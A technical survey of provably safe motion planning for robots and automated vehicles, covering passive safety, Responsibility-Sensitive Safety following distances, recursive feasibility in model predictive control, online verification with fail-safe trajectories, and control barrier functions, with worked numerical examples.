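In one simulation, Bouraine and colleagues placed a robot between a wall and an object that moved steadily towards it. The robot could only drive back and forth along a line, so a collision was certain from the start. It slowed to a stop, reversed away from the object and stopped again next to the wall. The robot was at rest when the object hit it after 7 s.

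In another simulation, 22 discs with a radius of 2.5 m moved at up to 15 m/s without regard for the robot or each other. The robot had the same top speed, could see 80 m and could brake at 7 m/s². Over several runs, it was at rest in every collision. The paper gives neither the number of runs nor the number of collisions, so the results do not show how often the robot was hit. Even when the robot keeps its promise, a collision can do a lot of damage, because the discs are about the size of a car and can hit it at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

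The guarantee also requires a lot of space. At its top speed of 15 m/s, the robot needs 16 m and just over 2 s to stop, and an oncoming disc could travel 32 m in that time. The robot can therefore drive at top speed only if it sees at least 48 m of clear ground, plus any allowance for reaction time.

On an ordinary laptop of the time, checking a single state took an average of 49 milliseconds with 4 objects and 138 milliseconds with 22. PassAvoid runs this check for each control it considers, so checking ten controls one after another among 22 objects would take about 1.4 seconds. Because the braking manoeuvre is checked, a slow computer makes the robot stop more often but does not by itself make it unsafe.

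*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012), a shorter conference paper, presents its simulations only as a proof of concept and its formal proof as the important result. PassAvoid chooses one step at a time and has no destination, so it sometimes drives into a collision that a robot planning further ahead would have avoided.

*Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues, 2014) addresses that weakness with PassPMP, which plans the robot's route one stretch at a time. While the robot drives one stretch, the planner builds a tree of possible continuations and keeps only those on which the robot remains passively safe. When planning time runs out, it selects the branch with the best combination of short remaining distance to the goal and short travel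 time. If no safe continuation exists from some point in the tree, the planner attaches a braking manoeuvre there.

A plan has to remain valid while the planner computes it and while the robot carries it out, so a planning cycle can last at most half as long as the period over which the planner predicts obstacle movements. With the speed and braking power from the PassAvoid simulation, the prediction covers about 2.1 s, so a cycle would have to be shorter than 1.1 s.

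In a simulation with 22 moving objects, the robot reached its goal and stopped there. On the way it slowed to 14 m/s although nothing was in its path, and later to about 3 m/s, both times because something might have been outside its view. Bouraine and colleagues conclude that PassPMP works better than PassAvoid, but they report no figures comparing the two and say they have yet to analyse how well PassAvoid approaches a goal.

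### Car following under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A bound on obstacle speed alone does not work on a motorway. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), can brake at 4 m/s², and treats the car in front as an obstacle that could come towards it at 30 m/s. The first two terms of the formula for D already add up to 337.5 m. Drivers do not keep such a gap, because the car ahead may brake hard but will not suddenly reverse at full speed.

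Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) bounds this braking instead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The minimum gap to the car in front is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and u that of the lead car. The follower may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The lead car brakes at c at most. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop. The last is the distance the lead car covers while stopping, which the follower can subtract because the lead car cannot stop on the spot.

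The rule works much like the loop invariant. While the gap exceeds d, the follower may drive as it likes within its acceleration limit. Once the gap shrinks to d, the follower has time ρ to respond, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap exceeds d again.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The follower needs 135 m to stop and the lead car needs 56 m, so the gap must be at least 79 m. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

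| Assumption | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 90 m | 3.0 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 103 m | 3.4 s |
| Lead car stops dead | 135 m | 4.5 s |

In the last row, the lead car crashes into a stationary lorry and stops far more abruptly than any brakes allow, so a follower that keeps 79 m is not guaranteed to avoid a collision.

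### Disputes over RSS

The most common objection, which the table illustrates, is that the guarantee is exact but the gap can double or halve depending on numbers that somebody has to choose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave this choice to regulation, and an advantage of their formula is that it makes the choice explicit. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, similarly specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated driving should make, such as how hard they may brake, but does not fix the values.

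Even agreed values may be wrong for a particular road. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined how slopes, curves and road friction affect the following distance. They point out that it may be impossible to guarantee safety on a steep, icy hill. In the example above, a follower that manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road would need 119 m instead of 79 m. If it always assumed the worst road, it would keep far more distance than it needs on a dry one. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own values. The proof then holds within each set, provided the car correctly recognises which one it is in.

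They also extended the formula to cover collisions during braking, which the original can miss because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. The car needs 6.25 m more than the lorry to stop. But it closes in by 12.5 m before it slows to the lorry's speed, so with a gap of 10 m it would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

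In dense traffic, other drivers will move into a gap of 79 m, and the automated car then has to fall back, which opens the next gap. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too closely is at fault, and the automated car only has to restore its distance. Until it has done so, it is not guaranteed to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes hard. Shorter gaps would attract fewer drivers, but they require more optimistic assumptions about braking or a faster response.

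Another objection to RSS, suggested by its name, is that it substitutes blame for safety. A car may keep every required distance and still be involved in many crashes that are legally someone else's fault. The same objection applies to passive safety and to Mitsch and colleagues' definition, under which a robot is safe if it is never to blame for a collision. Another RSS rule partly answers the objection by requiring a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another, whoever is at fault. The rule's effect depends on how well the car recognises these opportunities, which the following-distance proof does not cover. A fleet of cars that brake more abruptly than the drivers behind them expect could follow RSS perfectly and still be rear-ended more often than human drivers. To find out whether this happens, a regulator has to count all the fleet's collisions, including those for which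 it was not to blame.

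## Vehicles that re-plan while moving and always keep a way to stop

A following-distance rule determines when a car brakes but not how it reaches its destination. For that, the car needs a plan for at least the next few seconds, and it has to update this plan whenever something on its route changes. Good planners can do this many times a second, but the safety guarantee comes from a rule about which new plans the car may accept.

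### Renewing a plan on a small grid

Suppose a robot crosses a grid with four columns, A to D, and three rows, 1 to 3. It moves one cell per second, never diagonally, and must travel from A2 to D2. The direct route through B2 and C2 takes 3 s. When the robot reaches B2, it detects a crate in C2.

Most of the robot's earlier calculations are still correct, so it doesn't need to search for a new route from scratch. D* Lite, which Koenig and Likhachev published in 2002, is an algorithm that stores the distance from each cell to the goal. The crate blocks C2, which increases B2's distance from 2 cells to 4 and A2's from 3 to 5. The other nine distances stay the same. D* Lite starts at the changed cell, passes corrections on to its neighbours, and stops once the robot's route is correct. The robot then goes around the crate through B1, C1 and D1.

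RRTX, which Otte and Frazzoli introduced in 2014, makes similar repairs for robots that do not move on a grid. It builds a network of randomly chosen positions and reroutes the affected branches when an obstacle appears or disappears.

Both algorithms respond after the robot notices a change. A robot that knows in advance when each place will be free can also plan to wait. Suppose there is no crate, but a barrier blocks C2 from t = 1 s to t = 2 s. C2 then has two safe intervals, before and after the closure, while every other cell has one that never ends. Safe-interval path planning (Phillips and Likhachev, 2011) searches over pairs of a cell and a safe interval. This example has 13 pairs, whereas a search that copied the grid for every second would have 720 states for one minute. The algorithm needs only the earliest arrival time for each pair, because a robot that arrives early can wait.

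In the example, the robot reaches B2 at 1 s, waits one second and arrives at D2 at 4 s. It would arrive at 5 s if it took the detour. If the barrier stayed down until 4 s, the robot would arrive at 6 s by waiting, so the detour would be quicker.

The basic version of this method assumes that the robot can stop instantly, so a grid robot can always wait where it is if its information turns out to be wrong. But a car must start braking well before the place where it needs to wait, and news of a change may arrive too late for it to stop there.

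### Known obstacle paths do not make planning easy

Planning among moving obstacles can be very hard even for a robot that knows exactly where each of them will go. In 1985, Reif and Sharir proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard for a rigid body with a speed limit in three dimensions, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. In 1987, Canny and Reif showed that a much simpler version is still NP-hard, in which a point with a speed limit moves in a plane among convex polygons that move in straight lines at constant speed. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

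These results describe the worst case, and the difficulty comes from large numbers of obstacles. Reif and Sharir also found a polynomial-time algorithm for moving a polygon in the plane among a fixed number of obstacles that do not rotate. Grid planners avoid the difficulty by considering only certain positions and moves, so they may miss a route that exists. A vehicle's planner will sometimes find no route before its deadline, so the vehicle needs a fall-back plan.

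### Fifty plans a second and still no safe stop

Model predictive control is a common method for vehicles that need time to brake. At every step, the controller computes the best series of commands for a limited period ahead, called the horizon. It applies only the first command, measures the new state and repeats. Planning for all future time would be ideal but takes too much computation. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, therefore treat the condition each plan must meet at its end as crucial for safety.

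In *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020) simulated what can happen without a suitable condition. A vehicle moved along a line toward an obstacle at 20 m, with a target speed of 4 m/s. The vehicle could brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needed 8 m and 4 s to stop from its target speed. The controller re-planned every 0.02 s with a horizon of 2 s.

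At 4 m/s, the vehicle covers 8 m in 2 s, so the obstacle starts to affect the plan only when it is 8 m away. At that point, only immediate full braking can still prevent a collision. But a plan needs only gentle braking to stay short of the obstacle for the next 2 s. Neither of the two controllers without a stopping requirement kept to the limit at 20 m. Re-planning a thousand times a second would not have helped, because each plan would still have covered only the next 2 s.

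With the same horizon, a controller that had to end every plan at rest did stop in time. It never reached the target speed, because a vehicle that must be able to stop within 2 s at 1 m/s² can't go faster than 2 m/s. With a horizon of 4 s, it could have driven at 4 m/s.

Batkovic and colleagues removed the obstacle after 15 s. By then, a reference that kept moving at 4 m/s had reached 60 m, so the standard controller accelerated hard to catch up. The safe controller could slow down its timetable while it waited, so it continued smoothly. This matters for vehicles that often have to wait, because a vehicle that rushes to recover lost time has less room to react to the next unexpected event.

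In these simulations, the safe controller took an average of 55 milliseconds to compute each plan, but a new plan was due every 20 milliseconds. The simulation paused until each plan was ready, whereas real surroundings would keep moving. Batkovic and colleagues expect a more efficient program to be much faster. *Embedded Hierarchical MPC for Autonomous Navigation* (Benders, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) saves time by splitting the work between a slow planner that plans far ahead and a fast controller that follows its plan. On a small drone's onboard computer, this split allowed a planning horizon five times as long. The paper's proof of recursive feasibility covers only stationary obstacles.

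### How one safe plan leads to the next

The remedy is to accept a new plan only if it ends in a checked stop, and otherwise to follow the previous plan to its own stop. PassAvoid is based on this rule. Batkovic and colleagues prove a general version for model predictive control, including for constraints unknown in advance.

Let F(n|k) be the forbidden region at time n as the controller predicts it at step k. The theorem assumes that the controller starts with a safe plan, and that every plan ends in a state where the vehicle can remain without breaking a constraint, usually a standstill. The key assumption is that F(n|k+1) always lies inside F(n|k), so later information may free space that the controller had ruled out for time n, but may never rule out more.

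Suppose that at step k the controller has a safe plan that brings the vehicle to rest by time k + M. The vehicle carries out the first command and reaches the next state in the plan. The remaining states all avoid the forbidden regions that the controller predicted at step k. The regions it now predicts for the same moments are no larger, so the remaining states avoid these too. The horizon has moved forward, so the old plan ends one step too early, but the vehicle will be at rest by then and can stay there for another step. The rest of the old plan, extended by this step, is therefore a complete safe plan at step k + 1. The same argument applies at every later step, so the controller can always fall back on the old plan, though it will often find a better one.

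The proof also assumes that the vehicle moves exactly as its model predicts. The guide by Benders and colleagues extends the method to disturbances and measurement errors by keeping the planned trajectory farther from the constraints.

Predictions based on bounded motion satisfy the key assumption. In another simulation, Batkovic and colleagues represented an obstacle near a robot arm as a disc in the space of the arm's two joint angles. The obstacle could stray from its expected course by up to 0.03 radians per step, so the predicted disc's radius grew by 0.03 radians for each step into the future. One step later, the disc predicted for any given moment has a radius 0.03 radians smaller and a centre that has shifted by at most 0.03 radians, so it lies inside the old disc. Over the 1.5 s horizon, the radius grew from 0.03 to 1.53 radians. The arm slowed almost to a stop and reversed before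 it could continue.

An example with a walking person shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a robot drives at 4 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and re-plans once a second. A person stands 9.5 m ahead, and the robot assumes that people move at no more than 1.5 m/s. By t = 2 s, the person could be as close as 6.5 m from the robot's starting point. The robot plans to drive on for a second and then brake, which would bring it to rest at 6 m at t = 2 s.

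After one second, the robot is at 4 m. If the person has walked 1 m towards it, they are at 8.5 m and can get no closer than 7 m by t = 2 s, so the old plan is still safe. If they have run 3 m, they are at 6.5 m and could reach 5 m by t = 2 s even at walking pace. The forbidden region for that moment then includes the place where the robot had planned to stop. The robot cannot stop in less than 2 m, so it has no safe plan left. If the person keeps running at 3 m/s, the two collide about 0.4 s later, with the robot still moving at about 2.4 m/s.

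The theorem also relies on a convention that the position of a safely parked car is out of a pedestrian's reach, even though a pedestrian can physically walk into the car. The guarantee that Batkovic and colleagues give for a car is therefore a form of passive safety. It has little value if the car stops on a level crossing, so their definition lets designers restrict safe stops to places such as parking spaces and emergency lanes.

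### When new information rules out more space

Benders and colleagues warn in their guide that changing constraints can break recursive feasibility. Researchers can prove recursive feasibility by assuming that moving obstacles will avoid a robot if they can predict its path, but more often they assume that the robot knows regions containing every place the obstacles could go.

If the planner treated hidden space as empty, a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked truck violates the key assumption. Like PassAvoid, Batkovic and colleagues assume there is hidden traffic at the edge of view. They also require the planned trajectory to stay within the area that the sensors cover. When somebody appears, the planner already treats the places they could reach as forbidden, so the forbidden region does not grow.

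This can make a vehicle very slow. Suppose a car passes a parked truck with a gap of 1 m. A hidden person who steps out at 2 m/s would be in front of the car half a second after becoming visible. If the car needs 0.3 s to react, brakes at 8 m/s² and must stop by then, it can pass at no more than 1.6 m/s. With a gap of 2 m, the limit rises to 5.6 m/s, or about 20 km/h.

A gentle fall-back plan also has a drawback, according to *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018). Passengers prefer soft braking, but a longer stop requires a longer prediction, over which the regions that other road users could reach grow larger. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 14 m/s stops in 2 s, during which a pedestrian at 2 m/s covers 4 m. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 7 s, and the pedestrian could cover 14 m. The car would then reject many more of its intended plans,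 which might make the ride hesitant and less comfortable.

A planner needs a notice period before a new closure takes effect, because assuming hidden traffic does not help against one. An amber traffic light provides this notice. A car that approaches at 14 m/s, reacts in 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 38.5 m to stop. If amber lasts 3 s, every car less than 42 m from the line can cross it before red, and every car more than 38.5 m away can stop. A planner that expects amber at any time can therefore always do one or the other. If amber lasted only 2 s, a car between 28 m and 38.5 m from the line could do neither. With no notice, the same would be true of any car within 38.5 m, as it was of the robot at the slamming door.

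### Checking a plan against all legal traffic

Developers of automated cars cannot test every situation in advance. In *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore propose verifying each plan while the car is driving. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan had already demonstrated this kind of check in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

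Pek and Althoff describe a detailed version of this approach in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planner first proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The verifier then uses set-based prediction to compute, for each future moment, the set of places each road user could occupy within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The prediction includes only legal behaviour unless a road user has already broken a rule, in which case it adjusts to that person. Without this restriction, the sets would soon cover most of the road, as Fraichard warned.

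The verifier can accept the proposed trajectory even if it runs into one of these sets after a few seconds. It looks for the last moment at which the car could still leave the trajectory safely, which Pek and Althoff call the time-to-react, and tries to plan a fail-safe trajectory from there. The car may use the new plan only if this succeeds. Otherwise it continues with its previous plan, including the fail-safe part. The car starts at rest, where staying put is a fail-safe plan, so by the same induction as before, it always has one.

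The fail-safe trajectory can brake, swerve into a free lane or do both. Suppose the car travels at 12.5 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. It needs 23.3 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², but only 15.4 m to move 3.5 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of up to 8 m/s². At 5 m/s, braking needs less distance than swerving (4.6 m compared with 6.2 m). A fast car can therefore keep to its intended trajectory for longer if the next lane is free.

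In *Model Predictive Control for Multi-Agent Systems under Limited Communication* (Saccani, Fagiano and colleagues, 2023), each robot in a simulated group computes two plans that share the first command. One heads for the target on the assumption that no further robots come within communication range, and the other stays safe if they do. The robot commits only to the shared command, so it can choose between the plans at the next step.

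A verifier also needs to finish on time, even though its work grows with the number of road users. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse, cautious calculation and refine it for as long as time allows. If the calculation is interrupted, the verifier may reject a safe plan, but it does not approve a dangerous one.

The guarantee depends on the limits assumed in the prediction. In Pek and Althoff's test drives, the verifier assumed that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s, which excludes runners, and that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision still happens, the car can show that another road user broke the rules. They criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee also requires other people to follow rules. The main difference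 is that they specify the rules formally, so that an authority could check and certify them.

### Test drives and recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy. After 7 s, the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy.

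In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in ahead of the car and braked hard. The car was travelling at 12.56 m/s and swerved onto the shoulder after 3.25 s. A third experiment used a foam pedestrian with simulated movement, and the car swerved into the next lane and then stopped. In the experiments that Pek and Althoff describe in detail, the verifier took 13 to 26 milliseconds per plan.

The car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments, which is good evidence that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, even at lateral accelerations of up to 4.8 m/s². The experiments are much weaker evidence of how the car would perform on crowded streets, because the researchers used simple scenes and supplied the other road users' movements themselves.

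Pek and Althoff recorded four manual drives on a 17 km route near Munich to find out how often the verifier would intervene in dense traffic. They then ran the verifier on the recordings, treating the driver's current input as the proposed plan. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier checked 6,157 plans and could not verify 101 of them (1.64%). The table breaks these down, with numbers calculated from the published percentages.

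| Reason for the intervention | Number | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Verifier did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Optimisation software found no solution | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

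The unjustified interventions would have made the ride less smooth without making it less safe. When the software finds no solution, for example, the car continues with its previous fail-safe plan. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Most came from missing rules or map data, which developers can add.

Pek and Althoff conclude that their method could drastically reduce accidents. The recordings do not test this, since the verifier never controlled the car and the paper reports no accidents that it would have prevented. They show that a worst-case check need not stop a car in city traffic, at least when the worst case excludes illegal behaviour.

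### Points of no return

A vehicle can also prepare for an assumption to fail while it carries out a verified plan. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* (Pek, Koschi and colleagues, 2017) marks two points on the planned trajectory. Up to the point of no return, the vehicle can abandon the manoeuvre and remain safe indefinitely. Once it reaches the point of guaranteed arrival, it is safe again. In the passageway between them, its safety depends on other road users staying within the assumed limits.

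When the robot at the door drives at 1 m/s, its point of no return lies half a metre before the threshold. It spends half a second in the passageway, and a door that slams in that time will hit it or block its way. Slowing to 0.5 m/s cuts this exposure to a quarter of a second and the stopping distance to 12.5 cm.

When a car overtakes a lorry, driving faster can have the same effect. Suppose the car must gain 30 m on the lorry between the last point where it can drop back and the first where it can pull in. If the lorry travels at 20 m/s and the car at 25 m/s, this takes 6 s, during which an oncoming driver who speeds could invalidate the plan. If the car travels at 30 m/s, it takes 3 s. Pek and colleagues use overtaking as their numerical example and shorten such passageways before the vehicle sets off. Their method cannot restore the guarantee inside a passageway, but it reduces the time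 in which a violated assumption can cause a crash.

Researchers can also use escape routes to assess driving. *The Field of Safe Motion*, by Johnson, Engström and Victor, published by the robotaxi company Waymo, proposes a model that calculates whether a driver has a collision-free "out" at any given moment, based on what the driver can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do. A driver without an out may still avoid a collision, so the model can identify risky driving that accident statistics miss.

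### Fall-back plans for planners that nobody can verify

The induction argument holds regardless of how the proposed trajectory was produced. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested this with a planner that did not account for other traffic. In critical situations recorded on city streets, the car still executed only safe trajectories. They guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules.

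This makes the method attractive for planners that combine many components or use machine learning. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a car chooses among separate behaviour modules, and each module must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. A verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids every place other road users could occupy in the worst case. If a module fails, the car can fall back on this trajectory.

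*SanDRA* (2025) applies the approach to a language model that makes driving decisions. The verifier calculates which states the car can reach if it follows a decision, and removes those in which set-based prediction shows a possible collision with another vehicle. It computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. In these, the car can switch to an adaptive cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, rather than stop, which could itself be dangerous on a motorway.

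*SanDRA* checks the traffic rule on safe distances against the most likely movement of the vehicle ahead rather than all its possible movements. Its protection against collisions therefore covers more cases than this check does. If the vehicle ahead behaves unexpectedly, the car may come closer than the rule allows but still have a way to avoid a collision.

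## Drones and mobile robots with a safety filter for moving obstacles

A safety filter works on single commands, whereas a verifier checks a whole plan and, if the plan fails, the vehicle continues with an older one. Many times a second, the filter takes the command that the robot's ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as needed to keep the robot within its constraints. It never searches for a new route, so it needs little computing power and suits small drones and mobile robots. But it acts only on the present moment, so its designer has to put everything that matters about the next few seconds into a single function.

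### The condition on each command

That function is the barrier function h(x, t), which is non-negative exactly when the state x lies in the set that the robot must not leave at time t. For a drone near a moving obstacle, h could be the gap between them in metres. The filter permits a command u only if

(∂h/∂x)·f(x, u) + ∂h/∂t ≥ −a·h

Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under the command, and a is a positive constant. The left side is the total rate of change of h. Its first term comes from the robot's motion, and its second is the rate at which h would change if the robot stayed still. If a drone hovers while an obstacle approaches at 1.5 m/s, the first term is zero and the second is −1.5 m/s. The second term disappears when the obstacles are stationary, as *Obstacle Avoidance for Unicycle-Modelled Mobile Robots with Time-varying Control Barrier Functions* (Huang, Liu and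 colleagues, 2023) points out.

The right side limits how fast the gap may shrink. With a = 1 per second, a gap of 2 m may shrink at up to 2 m/s and a gap of 0.5 m at up to 0.5 m/s, while a gap of zero may not shrink at all. Increasing a lets the robot approach faster and react later.

If several commands satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed command. For many robots the condition is linear in u, so finding that command is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. Huang and colleagues add progress towards the goal to the same program as a condition that the filter may relax, so the robot gives up progress when it conflicts with safety.

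### Why the robot stays in the moving safe set

A set is forward invariant if a robot that starts in it never leaves it. Suppose the condition holds at all times. The quantity e^(at)·h then never decreases, because its rate of change is e^(at) times (dh/dt + a·h), and the condition keeps that sum at or above zero. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at)

With a = 1, a drone that starts with a gap of 2 m still has at least 0.74 m after one second and 0.10 m after three. The gap may become very small but never reaches zero.

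On the edge of the set, where h = 0, the condition only requires that h does not fall. Nagumo's theorem shows that this is enough to keep the robot inside a fixed set, because its motion never points outwards at the edge. *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) extends the result to moving sets by treating time as one more coordinate of the state. The paper also allows h to jump, but only upwards, so the result covers obstacles that vanish suddenly but not ones that appear suddenly, such as a slamming door.

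The argument assumes that a permitted command exists in every state the robot can reach. Control theorists call h a control barrier function only if this is true. According to Wiltz and Dimarogonas, most design methods for moving constraints require an explicit model of the movement or assume that the robot's motors are strong enough, and sometimes that their strength is unlimited.

### How fast the robot has to be

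The importance of motor limits is easiest to see with a robot that chooses its velocity directly. Let h be the gap to an obstacle that moves at up to V in any direction, and let u be the robot's speed away from it. In the worst case the obstacle heads straight for the robot, and the gap changes at the rate u − V. The condition becomes

u ≥ V − a·h

The table uses V = 1.5 m/s and a = 1 per second, for a robot with a top speed U of 1 m/s.

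| Gap | Required speed away from the obstacle | Within the robot's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | −0.5 m/s (it may approach) | Yes |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | Just |
| 0.25 m | 1.25 m/s | No |
| 0 m | 1.5 m/s | No |

As the gap approaches zero, the required speed approaches V. Safety can therefore be guaranteed indefinitely only if the robot's top speed U is at least V, whatever the value of a. The robot also needs open ground, because a wall behind it would block its retreat.

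A robot slower than the obstacle can only delay the collision. If it moves directly away at its full speed U from the start, and the obstacle follows at speed V, the gap h shrinks at V − U, so the robot is safe for h/(V − U) seconds. With a gap of 2 m and speeds of 1.5 m/s for the obstacle and 1 m/s for the robot, this gives 2/(1.5 − 1) = 4 s. Dodging sideways doesn't extend the time on open ground, since the obstacle can turn too.

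The filter may not achieve those 4 s, because it lets the robot approach at first. If the robot approaches as fast as the filter allows, the gap shrinks from 2 m to 0.5 m in 1.4 s. From then on, no command satisfies the condition. Even if the robot retreats at full speed, the obstacle closes the remaining 0.5 m in another second, 2.4 s after the start. A robot that cannot outrun an obstacle should therefore start retreating much earlier than the usual condition requires.

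Many small robots are slower than people. If a person 2 m away walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot backs away at its top speed of 0.2 m/s, the person reaches it in about 1.4 s. The robot's maker can still offer passive safety, which means the robot will be stationary if a collision happens, but no filter can guarantee that a determined pedestrian won't reach it.

The speed ratio matters only for an obstacle that could follow the robot. A drone can dodge a thrown ball that is much faster than it is, because the ball cannot turn. Designers can protect a robot that is slower than an obstacle if they know the obstacle can't change course quickly and build this knowledge into h.

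### Robots that cannot change velocity at once

A robot's motors produce acceleration, so it needs time to reach a new velocity. If h is the gap, the acceleration appears in neither term of the condition, so the filter cannot enforce the condition by changing the acceleration. A common workaround is for the filter to choose a velocity and a lower-level controller to track it. This works only if the robot can reach the chosen velocity quickly enough.

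A robot that uses all the freedom the filter allows must accelerate away from the obstacle at a rate equal to the closing speed multiplied by *a*. If the robot approaches at 1 m/s, the obstacle approaches at 1.5 m/s, and *a* is 2 per second, the robot needs 5 m/s². If it can manage only 1 m/s², the designer has to reduce *a* to 0.4 per second, and the filter intervenes at 6.25 m instead of 1.25 m.

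A less wasteful fix is to include the robot's velocity in h. A robot with an acceleration of 1 m/s² takes 2.5 s to go from 1 m/s towards the obstacle to 1.5 m/s away from it, and the gap shrinks by 3.1 m in that time. The designer can subtract this distance from the gap, so that h reaches zero while the robot can still match the obstacle's speed. The robot can then come twice as close as with the smaller a, although it still needs a top speed of at least V.

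Steering causes a similar problem for wheeled robots, which cannot move sideways. Turning on the spot does not change the distance between the robot's centre and an obstacle, so a filter based on that distance can control only the robot's speed. Huang and colleagues warn that the robot may deadlock, stopping in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. In their model, the robot's centre lies 15 cm ahead of the axle on which it turns. Turning then moves the centre sideways and changes its distance from the obstacle, so the filter can control the steering too.

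### Velocity obstacles

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving forward, so it can't avoid obstacles by braking, and neither can many ships. In *Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, Haraldsen, Wiig and colleagues (2023) designed a filter for such vehicles that relies on direction instead of distance.

Suppose a boat must stay at least 10 m from the centre of a stationary buoy and is now 20 m from it. Any course within 30° of the direct line to the buoy would bring the boat too close. These courses form a cone, which narrows to about 14.5° on each side when the boat is 40 m away. If the buoy drifts, the same cone applies to the boat's velocity relative to the buoy. Adding the buoy's velocity to every velocity in the cone gives the velocity obstacle, the set of the boat's own velocities that lead to a violation if both velocities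 stay constant.

The barrier function is the angle between the boat's velocity and the nearest edge of the set of velocities that lead to a collision, minus a small margin. If the boat is too slow, the obstacle may cross its path whichever way it turns, so Haraldsen and colleagues add a second barrier function that raises the speed until a safe heading exists. Earlier filters used the cone of relative velocities directly, but the angle is then undefined when the boat and the obstacle have the same velocity, for example when one boat follows another at the same speed.

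Their theorem guarantees that the vehicle avoids a single obstacle under three conditions:

- The vehicle's top speed exceeds the obstacle's by at least a margin κ.
- Its maximum acceleration exceeds the obstacle's.
- Its maximum turning rate is at least the obstacle's plus the sum of the two maximum accelerations divided by κ.

The vehicle must also start reacting far enough from the obstacle. The first condition is a slightly stricter version of the speed ratio. The third can be very hard to meet if κ is small, because a vehicle barely faster than the obstacle must turn quickly to stay out of the cone.

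In simulation, a vehicle with a top speed of 0.7 m/s passed four obstacles moving back and forth at 0.5 m/s, then eight circling at 0.525 m/s. It kept the required distances throughout without stopping or reversing, and sped up from its preferred 0.3 or 0.35 m/s when an obstacle came near.

However, the theorem does not cover these simulations. With κ = 0.05 m/s and acceleration limits of 0.25 m/s² for the vehicle and 0.1 m/s² for the first group, it requires a turning rate of at least 7 rad/s, but the simulated vehicle was limited to 0.5 rad/s. Haraldsen and colleagues describe the condition as conservative and say that κ can be much smaller than it requires. That may well be true, but then the good results depend on the courses these twelve obstacles happened to take.

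### Obstacles that close in from several sides

A filter that can handle each obstacle alone may fail when there are two. Suppose obstacles 1 m to a robot's left and right are both approaching at up to 1.5 m/s, with a = 1. The condition for the left obstacle requires the robot to move right at 0.5 m/s or faster, and the condition for the right obstacle requires it to move left at 0.5 m/s or faster. No command satisfies both, however strong the motors. On open ground, a fast robot could escape at right angles to the line between the obstacles, but that movement initially does not slow the closing of either gap, so it satisfies neither condition.

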